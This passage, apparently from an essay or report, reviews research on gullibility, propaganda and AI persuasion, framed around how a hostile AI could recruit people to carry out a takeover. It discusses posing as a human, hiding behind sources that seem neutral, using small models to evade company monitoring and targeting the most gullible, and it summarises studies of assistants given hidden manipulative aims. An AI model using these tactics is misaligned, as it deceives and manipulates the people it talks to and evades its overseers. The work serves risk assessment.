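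The second technique is to match messages to personality. Sandra Matz and her colleagues reported in 2017 that advertisements matched to Facebook users' personalities, such as lively ones for extroverts, got up to 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases than mismatched ones. The campaign behind the purchase figure reached about 3.1 million people and sold 390 products, or one for every 8,000 people. Dean Eckles and colleagues objected that Facebook's software had chosen who saw which advertisement instead of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Matching probably gives an advertiser a modest advantage. Knowing that someone needed money or had keys to a building would probably be more useful to a recruiter than knowing their personality.

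### The case against gullibility

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks people are much harder to fool than the famous experiments suggest. His book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) builds on the theory of epistemic vigilance, which Dan Sperber, Mercier and colleagues published in 2010. According to the theory, communication survives evolution only if it benefits listeners, on average, as well as speakers. If listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them until listeners did better by ignoring speech altogether. Humans depend on one another for information more than any other animal does, so they must have evolved ways to tell reliable messages from unreliable ones.

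Mercier argues that people first compare a message with what they already believe. If the two conflict, they tend to reject the message unless it is supported by good arguments or comes from a source they have reason to trust. They judge the source by what it is likely to know, how reliable it has been and whether its interests match theirs. Mercier says that people who are too tired or distracted to do this fall back on what they believed before, contrary to the common idea that exhausted people will believe anything.

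Several kinds of evidence support Mercier's view that people are not easily misled. In experiments on advice, people typically move only about a third of the way towards another person's estimate, although they would often do better to go halfway. During the Korean War, Chinese captors tried to convert several thousand American prisoners to communism, but only 21 chose not to go home. Mercier also cites many failures of mass propaganda. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, analysed experiments with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. Participants distinguished true news from false quite well, and they doubted true stories more often than they believed false ones. Lönnqvist points out that even in Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, the standard demonstration of conformity, people resisted an obviously wrong majority in about 68% of their answers.

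Mercier and Levine mostly describe different kinds of messages, so their views conflict less than they seem to. Participants in a news experiment know that they are there to judge the news, which is enough to make most people wary. Someone reading a work message is not looking for lies, and a well-made message conflicts with nothing she believes. Mercier's case is therefore stronger against an AI that tries to change people's beliefs than against one that offers them an ordinary job. Vigilance also depends partly on a source's reputation. An AI caught lying could switch to a new name, although people are warier of sources with no history.

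Mercier adds that people often hold strange beliefs without doing much about them. In 2016 a false rumour spread in the United States that a pizzeria in Washington was hiding a child-abuse ring. Many people told pollsters they believed it, but hardly any acted as if children were in danger. One man went to the restaurant with a rifle to free the supposed victims, and fired it before surrendering. Mercier sees him as an exception who shows how lightly the others held their belief, but one such person could be enough for a recruiter.

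### The average person and the easiest target

Most of the experiments above estimate an average, which reveals little about how susceptibility varies. For example, two towns of 10,000 people could have the same average even if everyone in the first has a 1% chance of agreeing to any suspicious request, while in the second 100 people always agree and the rest never do. A recruiter who asks everybody once would get about 100 acceptances in either town. But if the recruiter then makes a second request to those who accepted, about one person will agree in the first town and all 100 will in the second. A scheme with several steps therefore works far better where a few people are consistently easy to persuade.

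Real populations are somewhere between the two towns, and where they fall depends on what researchers measure. People hardly differ in their ability to detect lies, but they do differ in how much repetition sways them. In *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time*, De Keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues (2025) tested the same people in five sessions over 33 days and found substantial differences that persisted.

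Low average susceptibility to persuasion gives little protection against a plan that needs the help of any one willing person, such as Yudkowsky's laboratory scenario. The average matters more for a vote or a global disarmament campaign, which must persuade many people, so Mercier's evidence is highly relevant to those cases. Neither the average nor the chance of finding one willing helper is much use for predicting whether a particular executive could be persuaded.

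Fraud can be profitable even when only a few unusually gullible people fall for it. In 2012 Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, asked why many email swindlers claim to be from Nigeria when almost everyone knows that story. He argued that sending an email costs almost nothing, but following up on each reply takes hours of work. An absurd opening drives away people who would become suspicious later and leaves the few who might pay. An AI that could hold thousands of conversations cheaply would have less need to filter people this way and could use a more plausible opening, though it would then spend more time with people likely to catch on.

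Fraud victims vary in age and financial knowledge. A survey for the US Federal Trade Commission estimated that about 16% of American adults were victims of consumer fraud in 2017, although this included fraud involving products such as worthless weight-loss pills. Young adults report losing money to fraud more often than people in their seventies, but older victims typically lose more. In some American studies, victims of investment fraud scored higher than non-victims on tests of financial knowledge, perhaps because people with savings and an interest in investing receive more offers.

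Circumstances also seem to matter. In 2013 Peter Lichtenberg and colleagues analysed a survey of older Americans and found that 14% of those who were both the most depressed and the least socially fulfilled had experienced fraud in the previous five years, compared with about 4% of the others. Some of that gap may arise because the two groups differ in how likely they are to tell an interviewer about fraud.

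In 2019 Marguerite DeLiema and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people who had reported scams to the Better Business Bureau, a North American consumer organisation. Nearly half had dismissed the approach at once, 30% had responded without losing money, and 23% had paid. People who report scams are probably more alert than most, so these shares would not hold for everyone. Those who paid were more likely to have had nobody to discuss the offer with and less likely to have heard of that kind of scam. A recruiter with a new cover story would benefit from people's unfamiliarity with it only until warnings spread.

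## How far does propaganda change what a population believes and does?

Yudkowsky's laboratory scenario may need only one gullible stranger, but Bostrom's disarmament campaign has to win over most of a country. Mercier thinks propaganda, meaning messages sent to a large audience to serve the sender's own ends, usually fails, despite its reputation for winning people over easily. Some researchers have found that a single radio or television station changed how people voted, or even drew them into mass killing, while others have found that expensive campaigns changed almost nobody's vote.

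### Measuring the effect of a message

In a 2003 survey of 8,634 Americans, 33% of Fox News viewers wrongly believed that weapons of mass destruction had been found in Iraq, compared with 22% of the whole sample. As DellaVigna and Kaplan point out in *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, this difference does not prove that the channel convinced anybody, because people who already believed in the weapons may have preferred to watch it. Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, in which something unrelated to people's opinions, such as a hill or a cable company's contract, determines who can receive a message.

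Even a fair comparison between places understates what a message did to those who heard it, because many residents never tuned in. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, a review of research on voters, shoppers, donors and investors, correct for this by calculating the persuasion rate, f:

f = (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

Here y is the share of people who take the action the message promotes, e is the share who receive the message, and y0 is the share who would have acted without it. T stands for the group the message was meant to reach and C for the control group.

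Suppose a new radio station backs a political party, and its signal covers the north of a country but little of the south. In the north 60% of people listen, compared with 10% in the south. The party gets 42% of the vote in the north and 40% in the south. Dividing the 2-point difference in votes by the 50-point difference in listening gives 4%. But 40% of people would have voted for the party anyway, so only 60% were available to persuade. Dividing 4% by 0.6 gives a persuasion rate of about 6.7%, or one in every 15 listeners who did not already support the party. (Strictly, y0 is slightly below 40%, because a few southerners heard the station too, but allowing for that only lowers the rate to 6.6%.)

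A high persuasion rate does not always mean that many people acted. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give the example of a mailing that reaches a tenth of voters and raises turnout by one percentage point, where 80% of people vote anyway. Its persuasion rate is 50%. The rate also depends on how researchers calculate it. Before Virginia's 2005 election for governor, researchers gave some households a free subscription to the *Washington Post*, and people in those households were more likely to report voting Democratic. DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculate a persuasion rate of about 20% for this experiment, using the 56% of the control group who voted Democratic as the baseline. DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Fox News Effect* (2007), use a baseline of 29% and get 11%.

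*Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* argues that the usual formula for the persuasion rate often overstates it. The formula treats the people who tune in when a station arrives as typical of the population, but they may differ in how many were already convinced. It also gives only a net figure, so a station that won over 10% of its listeners and drove away 4% would look the same as one that won over 6% and drove away none.

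With those cautions, the rates that DellaVigna and Gentzkow collected are still useful for comparison.

| Message | What people did | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Canvassers at the door, New Haven, 1998 | Voted | 15.6% |
| Cards in the post, same election | Voted | 1.0% |
| Fox News on cable, United States, 2000 | Voted Republican | 11.6% |
| Independent television, Russia, 1999 | Voted for the opposition | 7.7% |
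| *Denver Post* endorsement of Al Gore, 2000 | Said they would vote for Gore | 6.5% |
| *New York Times* endorsement of Gore, 2000 | Said they would vote for Gore | 2.0% |
| Doorstep appeal for an unfamiliar charity, 2008 | Gave money | 11.0% |

The figure for the cards is a lower bound because the calculation assumes that everyone read them, and nobody knew how many people actually did.

### Television in the United States and Russia

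Fox News, a conservative cable channel, began broadcasting in October 1996. It had to persuade each local cable company to carry it, so neighbouring towns got it in different years. By November 2000, about a fifth of American towns with cable had it. DellaVigna and Kaplan compared how the vote changed between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections in 9,256 towns with and without the channel. They found that its arrival raised the Republican vote share by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. Towns that later got Fox News had not been moving towards the Republicans in earlier elections, which makes it less likely that the channel simply went where its politics were becoming popular.

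The estimated share of Fox News's non-Republican viewers who changed their vote depends on who counts as a viewer. Counting everyone who recalled watching in the past week gives 3% to 8%. Counting only people whose viewing diary showed at least one full half-hour gives 11% to 28%, because the same number of extra votes is divided among far fewer viewers.

Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, found that nearly 40% of the places the earlier study had counted as lacking Fox News in 2000 actually had it. Such errors would normally make an effect look smaller than it is, but the estimate with better data was lower, at 0.26 to 0.36 points.

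Martin and Yurukoglu also tested the effect using cable channel numbers. People watch a channel more if its number is low, and the numbers depended largely on when channels joined each local system. A typical difference in Fox News' number led people to watch about 2.5 minutes more per week. Among those who watched more for this reason, the Republican vote was 0.3 points higher. The number of MSNBC, which became a liberal channel around 2006, had no clear effect on voting.

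They then built a model of viewers whose opinions drift towards those of the channels they watch. In the model, removing Fox News from cable would have lowered the Republican vote share by 0.46 percentage points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. The effect grew as the channel's audience doubled and its coverage became more conservative. The figure for 2000 fits the direct comparison between towns. The figure for 2008 is much less certain, since by then almost every cable system carried the channel, leaving few places without it for comparison.

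A shift of a fraction of a percentage point can decide a close election. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that Fox News gained the Republicans about 200,000 votes nationwide in 2000, when George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. But a propagandist could not have known beforehand that the election would be so close, and in most elections the same effort would have changed only the winner's margin.

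Russian television had a larger effect in the parliamentary election of December 1999, when NTV was the only national channel independent of the government. Its signal reached about three-quarters of the population, and the gaps in coverage had little to do with local politics. Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011) found in *Media and Political Persuasion* that where people could receive NTV, the government's party did 8.9 percentage points worse, the main opposition parties together did 6.3 points better, and turnout was 3.8 points lower.

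The Russian audience was easier to influence than the American one. The government's party, Unity, was only about three months old, so few Russians can have had firm opinions about it. In a survey by Enikolopov and colleagues, 11% of respondents with recorded voting intentions planned to vote for Unity, but 28% of those with recorded votes later said they had. NTV also had a much larger share of the audience than Fox News did. In the same survey, 61% of respondents watched NTV, whereas in 2000 only about 17% of Americans had watched Fox News in the previous week.

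### Radio in Germany and Rwanda

In a study published in 2015, Maja Adena and colleagues used the location and power of radio transmitters to predict how well each German district could receive broadcasts, then compared districts with good and poor reception. When the democratic government began airing political news in its own favour, support for the Nazis grew more slowly where reception was good. A few years later, Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and his party took over the airwaves. Good reception then helped the Nazis in the election five weeks later.

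The Nazi vote rose from 33% in November 1932 to 44% in March 1933, but radio accounts for only part of the increase. By March, the police were arresting communists and stormtroopers were attacking opponents in the street. Comparing districts with good and poor radio reception helps separate the effect of the broadcasts from that of the intimidation, as long as the violence was not also worse where reception was good.

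Adena and colleagues found that radio later helped the Nazi Party recruit members and encouraged people to denounce Jews to the authorities. Broadcasts against Jews worked best where anti-Semitism had long been strong, as measured by medieval pogroms and by votes for anti-Semitic parties before the First World War, and seem to have backfired where it had been weak.

Such backfiring is unusual. Coppock (2016) looked for it in 20 American experiments in which people received political information, and found no group that moved away from the message, whatever its members had believed beforehand. Most of the changes in attitude lasted at least ten days. Both findings may be right, because seeing evidence on a policy in a survey experiment is very different from living under a regime that calls for the persecution of one's neighbours.

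In 1994, the Rwandan radio station RTLM urged the Hutu majority to attack the Tutsi minority during a genocide that killed at least half a million people. Hills blocked the signal in some villages but not in others nearby. In a 2014 study, David Yanagizawa-Drott compared how many people were later prosecuted for violence in villages with and without reception. He estimated that the station was responsible for about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10% of the participation in the violence. Militia violence also increased in villages near those with reception, and this indirect effect was larger than the direct one.

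Other researchers dispute this. In 2007, the political scientist Scott Straus argued that the broadcasts did not match the pattern of the violence well. Most of the perpetrators he interviewed said that local leaders and armed groups had recruited them in person. He concluded that radio had some influence but could not explain why most of the killing started or why most people joined in. Gordon Danning argued in 2018 that a signal in a village is weak evidence that people there listened to the station, since many households had no radio. Prosecutions are also an imperfect measure of violence, because they depend on witnesses who survived and were willing to testify.

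Straus and Yanagizawa-Drott disagree less than they might appear to. If Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate is correct, about 90% of the participation would have happened without RTLM. The station could also have affected many people who never heard it, if it drew in a few local organisers who then recruited others door to door. But Danning's objection is harder to reconcile with the estimate, and the figure of 51,000 is disputed.

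### Campaigns, advertisements and social media

Americans in a presidential election receive propaganda from all sides, and one more message seems to make little difference. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact, such as visits, phone calls and letters, with nine of their own. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero.

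Campaigns could, however, change votes in primaries, where voters choose between candidates of the same party, and in referendums. Contacting people months before a general election sometimes changed their stated choice, but the effect had faded by election day. Campaigns also had some success when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign had worked hard to identify voters who would care about it.

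Campaign advertisements change voters' opinions only slightly. In 2020 Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck reported 59 experiments with 34,000 people, run during the 2016 presidential campaign. Participants watched real campaign advertisements or an unrelated commercial. On average, a political advertisement moved opinions of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and vote intentions by 0.7 percentage points. The effect on vote intentions was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The effects hardly varied with who paid for the advertisement, whether it attacked or praised, or which party the viewer preferred. This counts against the idea that a persuader could be much more effective just by matching messages to individuals, at least with the messages campaigns used in 2016.

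Social media companies can change what people see for months. Around the 2020 US election, academics worked with researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to alter the feeds of randomly selected users who had consented. One experiment replaced Facebook's usual ranking with the newest posts first. Another cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Each included more than 23,000 Facebook users and lasted about three months. The experiments greatly changed what people saw but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or their dislike of the other party.

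In a third experiment, researchers paid people to stop using Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the vote. Leaving had almost no effect on turnout, on opinions of the candidates or on hostility between the parties. Leaving Facebook may have reduced support for Donald Trump slightly, but the result did not meet the standard of evidence the researchers had set in advance.

These experiments do not rule out that social media has political influence. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the control group was not using Facebook's ordinary feed. The experiments also changed the feeds of only a small share of users, while their friends, newspapers and politicians carried on as before. Changing everyone's feed for ten years might have different effects. The researchers also did not try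 to push users towards one candidate, whereas a propagandist in control of the feed would.

Foreign propaganda on Twitter is closer to what a hostile AI might try from outside. In 2023 Gregory Eady and colleagues studied nearly 1,500 Americans who had answered surveys during the 2016 campaign and shared their Twitter accounts. They worked out which of them could have seen posts from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that posed as ordinary Americans online. One percent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and most of it went to people who already strongly identified as Republicans. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed had about four posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians.

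Users who saw more of the Russian posts did not change their attitudes or votes any differently from those who saw fewer. The study was not an experiment, and its sample was too small to rule out a very small effect. It also did not examine other platforms, the emails that Russian hackers stole and leaked, or the Americans whom Russian operatives hired. The posts were cheap to write and reached tens of millions of people, but they seem to have achieved very little on Twitter.

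### Why some propaganda works and most does not

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a small effect. Fox News moved a town's vote by half a point or less, no more than the 0.7 points found in the advertising experiments. The channel's effect looks large because only a minority of each town watched it. If half the participants in the experiments already favoured the candidate, a 0.7-point effect would imply a persuasion rate of 1.4%, which is lower than any of the estimates for Fox News, though not drastically lower. Comparing thousands of towns can also detect effects too small to distinguish from noise in a single experiment.

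Length of exposure explains some of the remaining differences. Fox News viewers heard the same point of view for years, whereas the effects of single advertisements fade quickly. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe an experiment in which a candidate for governor of Texas let researchers randomize when his television advertisements ran in each media market. The advertisements made him noticeably more popular, but only briefly. But length is not enough by itself, since three months of a different Facebook feed did not measurably change attitudes.

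A message also has more effect when it has few rivals. Fox News had a smaller effect in towns with more cable channels. In an earlier version of the Russian study, Enikolopov and colleagues found that NTV had less influence on people who knew more about politics or got their news elsewhere, and more influence on pensioners, who watched a lot of television. The government controlled German radio, so listeners could not easily turn to a rival domestic station. By contrast, the campaigns that Kalla and Broockman studied faced opponents who were also campaigning, so the experiments measured what one side gained from an extra visit or letter, not what it would gain if it had no opposition.

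Martin and Yurukoglu simulated how far the American cable news channels could have moved the 2008 vote by switching from the politics that most helped one party to the politics that most helped the other. CNN, the most powerful channel in the model, could have moved it by about 19 points alone, and a single owner of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC could have moved it by 29. Both figures are extreme and depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Viewers' ability to change the channel also limited propaganda in the simulation. By 2008, Fox News was already about as conservative as it could usefully be, because moving further right would have driven away the viewers it was most likely to convert.

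People are easier to persuade about things they know little about. DellaVigna and Gentzkow cite a study of advertisements for a new yogurt. For households that had never bought it, one extra advertisement a week increased purchases as much as a 10-cent price cut. For households that had tried it, the effect was a fifth as large and could not be distinguished from zero. Most voters in an American general election know which party they prefer, so they are like the households that had tried the yogurt. Voters in a primary or a referendum, and Russians considering a three-month-old party, are more like the households that had never bought it.

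Propaganda's effect also depends on whether the audience knows what the sender wants. The *New York Times*'s expected endorsement of Al Gore, a Democrat, had much less effect than the *Denver Post*'s unexpected one. American newspapers between 1868 and 1928 openly declared their party, and their arrival or closure had no significant effect on the parties' vote shares. DellaVigna and Gentzkow suggest that readers discounted the papers' declared bias. If they are right, a hostile AI would have good reason to hide behind sources that seem neutral, as long as nobody exposed them.

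DellaVigna and Kaplan thought viewers might learn to discount Fox News. A new viewer cannot tell whether the channel praises a candidate because of the candidate's merits or because of its own bias, but a regular viewer should work it out after a while. If so, the channel's influence should have faded by 2004, but it did not. This suggests that people allow too little for a bias even after they have had years to notice it. However, the audience was also growing, which could have hidden a decline in the effect on each viewer.

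Prior agreement seems to matter most when propagandists want people to do something drastic. Anti-Semitic broadcasts worked where anti-Semitism was already common. People who already agree may still hold back because they fear punishment or acting alone. A public broadcast can remove that fear, since each listener knows that others have heard it too. RTLM may have worked partly this way, by signalling that the authorities approved of the killing and that others were taking part.

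In an experiment published in 2019, Eric Arias tested whether a shared audience matters by having residents of a Mexican town listen to a radio drama that condemned violence against women. Those who listened privately hardly changed their views, while those who heard it in public, knowing that their neighbours had heard it too, became less accepting of such violence. Both groups heard the same content, so the difference probably came from what people thought their neighbours would now believe. This is one small study on a very different subject from genocide, but it tests the effect of a shared audience more cleanly than any historical case can.

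### Converting opponents and mobilising sympathisers

Propaganda can get more people to act by converting those who disagreed or by mobilising those who already agreed or at least did not object. The persuasion rate counts both conversion and mobilisation as successes. In a two-party election, converting an opponent changes the margin by twice as much as mobilising a supporter, because it takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other.

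Mobilising people is usually easier than changing their minds. In 1924 the political scientist Harold Gosnell sent some Chicago residents a card reminding them to register to vote. Of those who received the card, 42% registered, compared with 33% of those who did not receive it, a persuasion rate of about 13%. Canvassers in New Haven who encouraged people to vote achieved a rate of 15.6%. Kalla and Broockman's finding of zero effect concerns which candidate people choose, not whether they vote, so it does not contradict these results.

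It is hard to tell whether Fox News mobilised non-voters or converted Democrats. In *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, DellaVigna and Kaplan used turnout to try to separate the two effects. When they compared towns within the same congressional district, the channel had raised turnout by about 0.5%. If all of the extra voters chose the Republicans, Fox News had mobilised 4.6% of the non-voters who watched it and converted 2.5% of the Democrats. When they compared towns within the same county, turnout had risen by 1.8%, which would mean the channel mobilised 26% of its non-voting viewers, enough to explain the whole Republican gain without any conversions.

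If some of the new voters chose the Democrats, conversion must have been more common. Depending on the assumptions, mobilisation explains between a sixth of the effect and all of it. A rate of 26% also seems implausibly high for a channel that many people watched only occasionally, which is a reason to prefer the comparison within districts.

Propaganda can also discourage people from voting. Turnout fell in the parts of Russia that received NTV, so some of the government's losses may have come from supporters who stayed home. A persuader who only wants to weaken one side could find this easier than winning people over.

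To get a country to disarm, a hostile AI would have to change the opinions of a huge number of people, and no study of a free press has found an effect close to that. To start a riot, it would only need to convince enough people who are already angry that others will join them. It could do this without changing anyone's opinion, but only where the anger already existed. It would also have little control over what followed, because people acting on their own convictions may not do what the AI needs. They would have no reason to carry out a specific errand, such as delivering an envelope to a particular office.

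## How persuasive is AI in conversation?

Unlike a television channel, a chatbot can hold a separate conversation with each person and answer their objections. Early AI systems gained little from this. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a 2023 review by Huang and Wang that combined the results of 121 experiments involving 53,977 people. AI influenced attitudes and behaviour about as much as human communicators did, but it had less influence on what people intended to do.

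The first result to attract wide attention came in 2024, when Thomas Costello and colleagues reported that conversations with a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect was still present two months later. In 2026 Costello's group found that AI could also talk people into such beliefs. By then researchers had moved on to the harder question of whether AI could outperform professional persuaders.

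### AI against experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in Britain, in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with a persuader, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated the statement again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

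The AI systems, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, moved opinions by about 13 points more than the control conversation did, a larger shift than any group of humans achieved.

| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
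| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The experts had good reason to try hard. The best in each group won £1,000, and the canvassers earned £140 an hour. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them, and the canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. None of the 275 people who argued against the AI in the first two experiments clearly beat its average.

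An effect of 13 points is very large for political persuasion. The campaign advertisements in the 2016 experiments moved opinions of a candidate by only about 1 point on the same scale. But those viewers watched a short advertisement about famous politicians, while these participants spent a quarter of an hour on one policy that many of them had probably thought little about. People tend to change their minds more easily about unfamiliar things, and the AI's lead over humans was somewhat larger among participants who knew less about the issue.

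Who took part also matters, because the participants were paid volunteers earning about £12 an hour, unlike the Reddit users who unknowingly argued with researchers' AI accounts. They were strangers to the persuaders, so we can infer little from the results about how an AI would fare against a friend or a family doctor. The conversations were in writing, which suits a chatbot better than a canvasser used to talking on doorsteps. The rules also slowed the human persuaders, who could not paste in prepared text or start typing before their partner had replied.

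### Speed, length and the number of claims

Speed was very important. The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second.

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap from both sides. They gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters then wrote longer messages with more facts in them, but they became only about 1 point more persuasive, a change that could be due to chance. Compared with the AI in the same experiment, they had trailed by 6.0 points before coaching and trailed by 4.1 afterwards. (The 4.6 in the table uses the AI's average over three experiments.)

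The researchers also made some of the AI systems write messages about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them. Under these limits, the AI's estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a confidence interval from about −1.7 to 1.6 points.

Hackenburg's team thinks speed and length matter because they let the AI fit in more factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the slowed version. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to think their partner had made things up, which is roughly what Levine's truth-default theory would predict.

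The evidence for this explanation is good but incomplete. The researchers controlled the speed and length of the AI's messages, not the number of claims, and long, rapid messages may also leave people less time to think of objections. The figures imply that the debaters made only about five claims per conversation after coaching, yet they did as well as a slowed AI that made 12. The debaters' claims therefore seem to have been more persuasive on average, for reasons the experiment does not identify. It is unclear why more claims would help. Each one may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

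The slowed AI is probably the better guide to what a hostile AI could do while posing as a human. A supposed human dispatcher who sent 300 words in under a second would soon arouse suspicion, and participants rated the slowed version as more human than the fast one. Writing at a human pace, the AI would lose its lead over the best debaters, but it would still be about as persuasive as they are and could hold thousands of conversations at once.

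### Size, training and personal data

An earlier and larger project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*), tested what makes one chatbot more persuasive than another. In it, 19 language models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues.

Larger models were slightly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Changes developers made after a model's initial training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

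Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, and used it to choose the chatbot's replies. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. Many such models can run on a laptop. A persuader would therefore not need the largest systems, which only a few companies can afford, and those companies could not stop it by monitoring their customers.

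Simply telling the models to supply facts and evidence also raised the average effect, from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Some techniques from psychology, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than just telling the models to be as persuasive as possible. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Hause Lin and colleagues likewise found that AI could persuade voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* notes that the AI did so mainly by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

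Knowing about the listener made models only slightly more persuasive. The 2025 team gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and trained others on details such as age and party. This added 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than 1. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But a 2024 study by Sandra Matz and colleagues found that AI-written messages were more persuasive when they matched people's psychological profiles. Matching may help with some kinds of profile or product but not with politics.

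So far, most of the measured gains in persuasion have come from methods that work on nearly everyone. This is a mild surprise for anyone who expected, as Kokotajlo did in 2020, that software would gain an advantage by learning what works on each narrow type of person. Tailoring may come to matter more, since age and party are crude information compared with what a chatbot could learn about someone over months of use.

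Researchers disagree on how much the conversation itself contributes. In the 2025 experiments, talking with an AI changed opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message written by the same model. Argyle's team found no clear advantage for interactive messages. In both cases, a single message had most of the effect of a conversation, and it is far easier to get a stranger to read 200 words than to talk for ten minutes.

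### How long the effect lasts

In the first of the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained a month later.

The effects faded much more over a longer follow-up. In September 2026, 2,782 participants from the first three of the expert experiments rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on these participants had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The researchers had registered the experiments in advance but not the follow-up, though the decline is too large for that to matter much.

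This fading would hinder some of a hostile AI's plans more than others. Bostrom's disarmament campaign would have to hold a majority's support for years, so the AI would need to keep talking to people, and it is not known whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or whether the conversations stop working. For a single errand like Dana's, which took an afternoon, the AI would only need the person to stay convinced until it was done.

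### Assistants with a hidden aim

The participants in these political experiments could see that their partner was arguing for something. An assistant that pretends to help is closer to manipulation. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025) tested such assistants on 233 people. Each participant considered invented situations about either what to buy or how to handle an emotional problem, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Some participants discussed the situations with an assistant that tried to help them, and others with one that secretly pushed a harmful option.

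In the emotional situations, about 42% of choices shifted to a harmful option after a talk with a manipulative assistant, compared with 13% after one with the helpful assistant. In the financial situations, about 60% shifted with the manipulative assistants. The paper gives both 28% and 36% for the helpful assistant in those situations, but the gap is large either way. More than three-quarters of the participants still described the manipulative assistants as helpful.

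Part of the gap is probably due to good advice rather than manipulation, because the helpful assistant led many people to the best option. No group made the choices without an assistant, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from manipulation. The choices were also hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by picking a bad product.

An assistant given a hidden aim and a list of known psychological tactics was no more effective at changing people's choices than one given only the hidden aim. The tactics may have made the manipulation easier to notice. In the financial situations, 29% of people who used the assistant with the tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13% of those who used the one without them.

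Researchers at Google DeepMind found something similar in a much larger set of trials, described in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They had 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India discuss public policy, investments or food supplements with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In one version, they gave the AI a hidden aim and told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another, they gave it the same aim but told it not to deceive anybody. The control group read cards that argued for the same conclusion as the AI.

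In the policy conversations, 30% of the AI's replies contained manipulative tactics when it was told to use them, and 9% did when it was given only the goal. Yet the two versions were usually about equally effective. Conversations with more appeals to fear or guilt tended to be less successful, though the AI may have made those appeals because people were already resisting. Counting manipulative phrases is therefore a poor way to judge how dangerous a system is, since an AI that sounds reasonable may be just as effective and much harder to spot.

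The results also varied a lot by subject. Compared with the cards, the AI was most effective on investments and least effective on food supplements, where the version without manipulative tactics strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did. The supplement cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they presented the arguments as reviews by other users. Results in India differed from those in the two Western countries on nearly every measure, so findings from British volunteers, who supply much of the evidence on AI persuasion, may not hold elsewhere.

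### From opinions to actions

A recruiter needs people to act, regardless of what they believe. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could go to a separate website and sign with their name and email address. The study, which had 14,779 participants, counted people as signing only if they completed every step.

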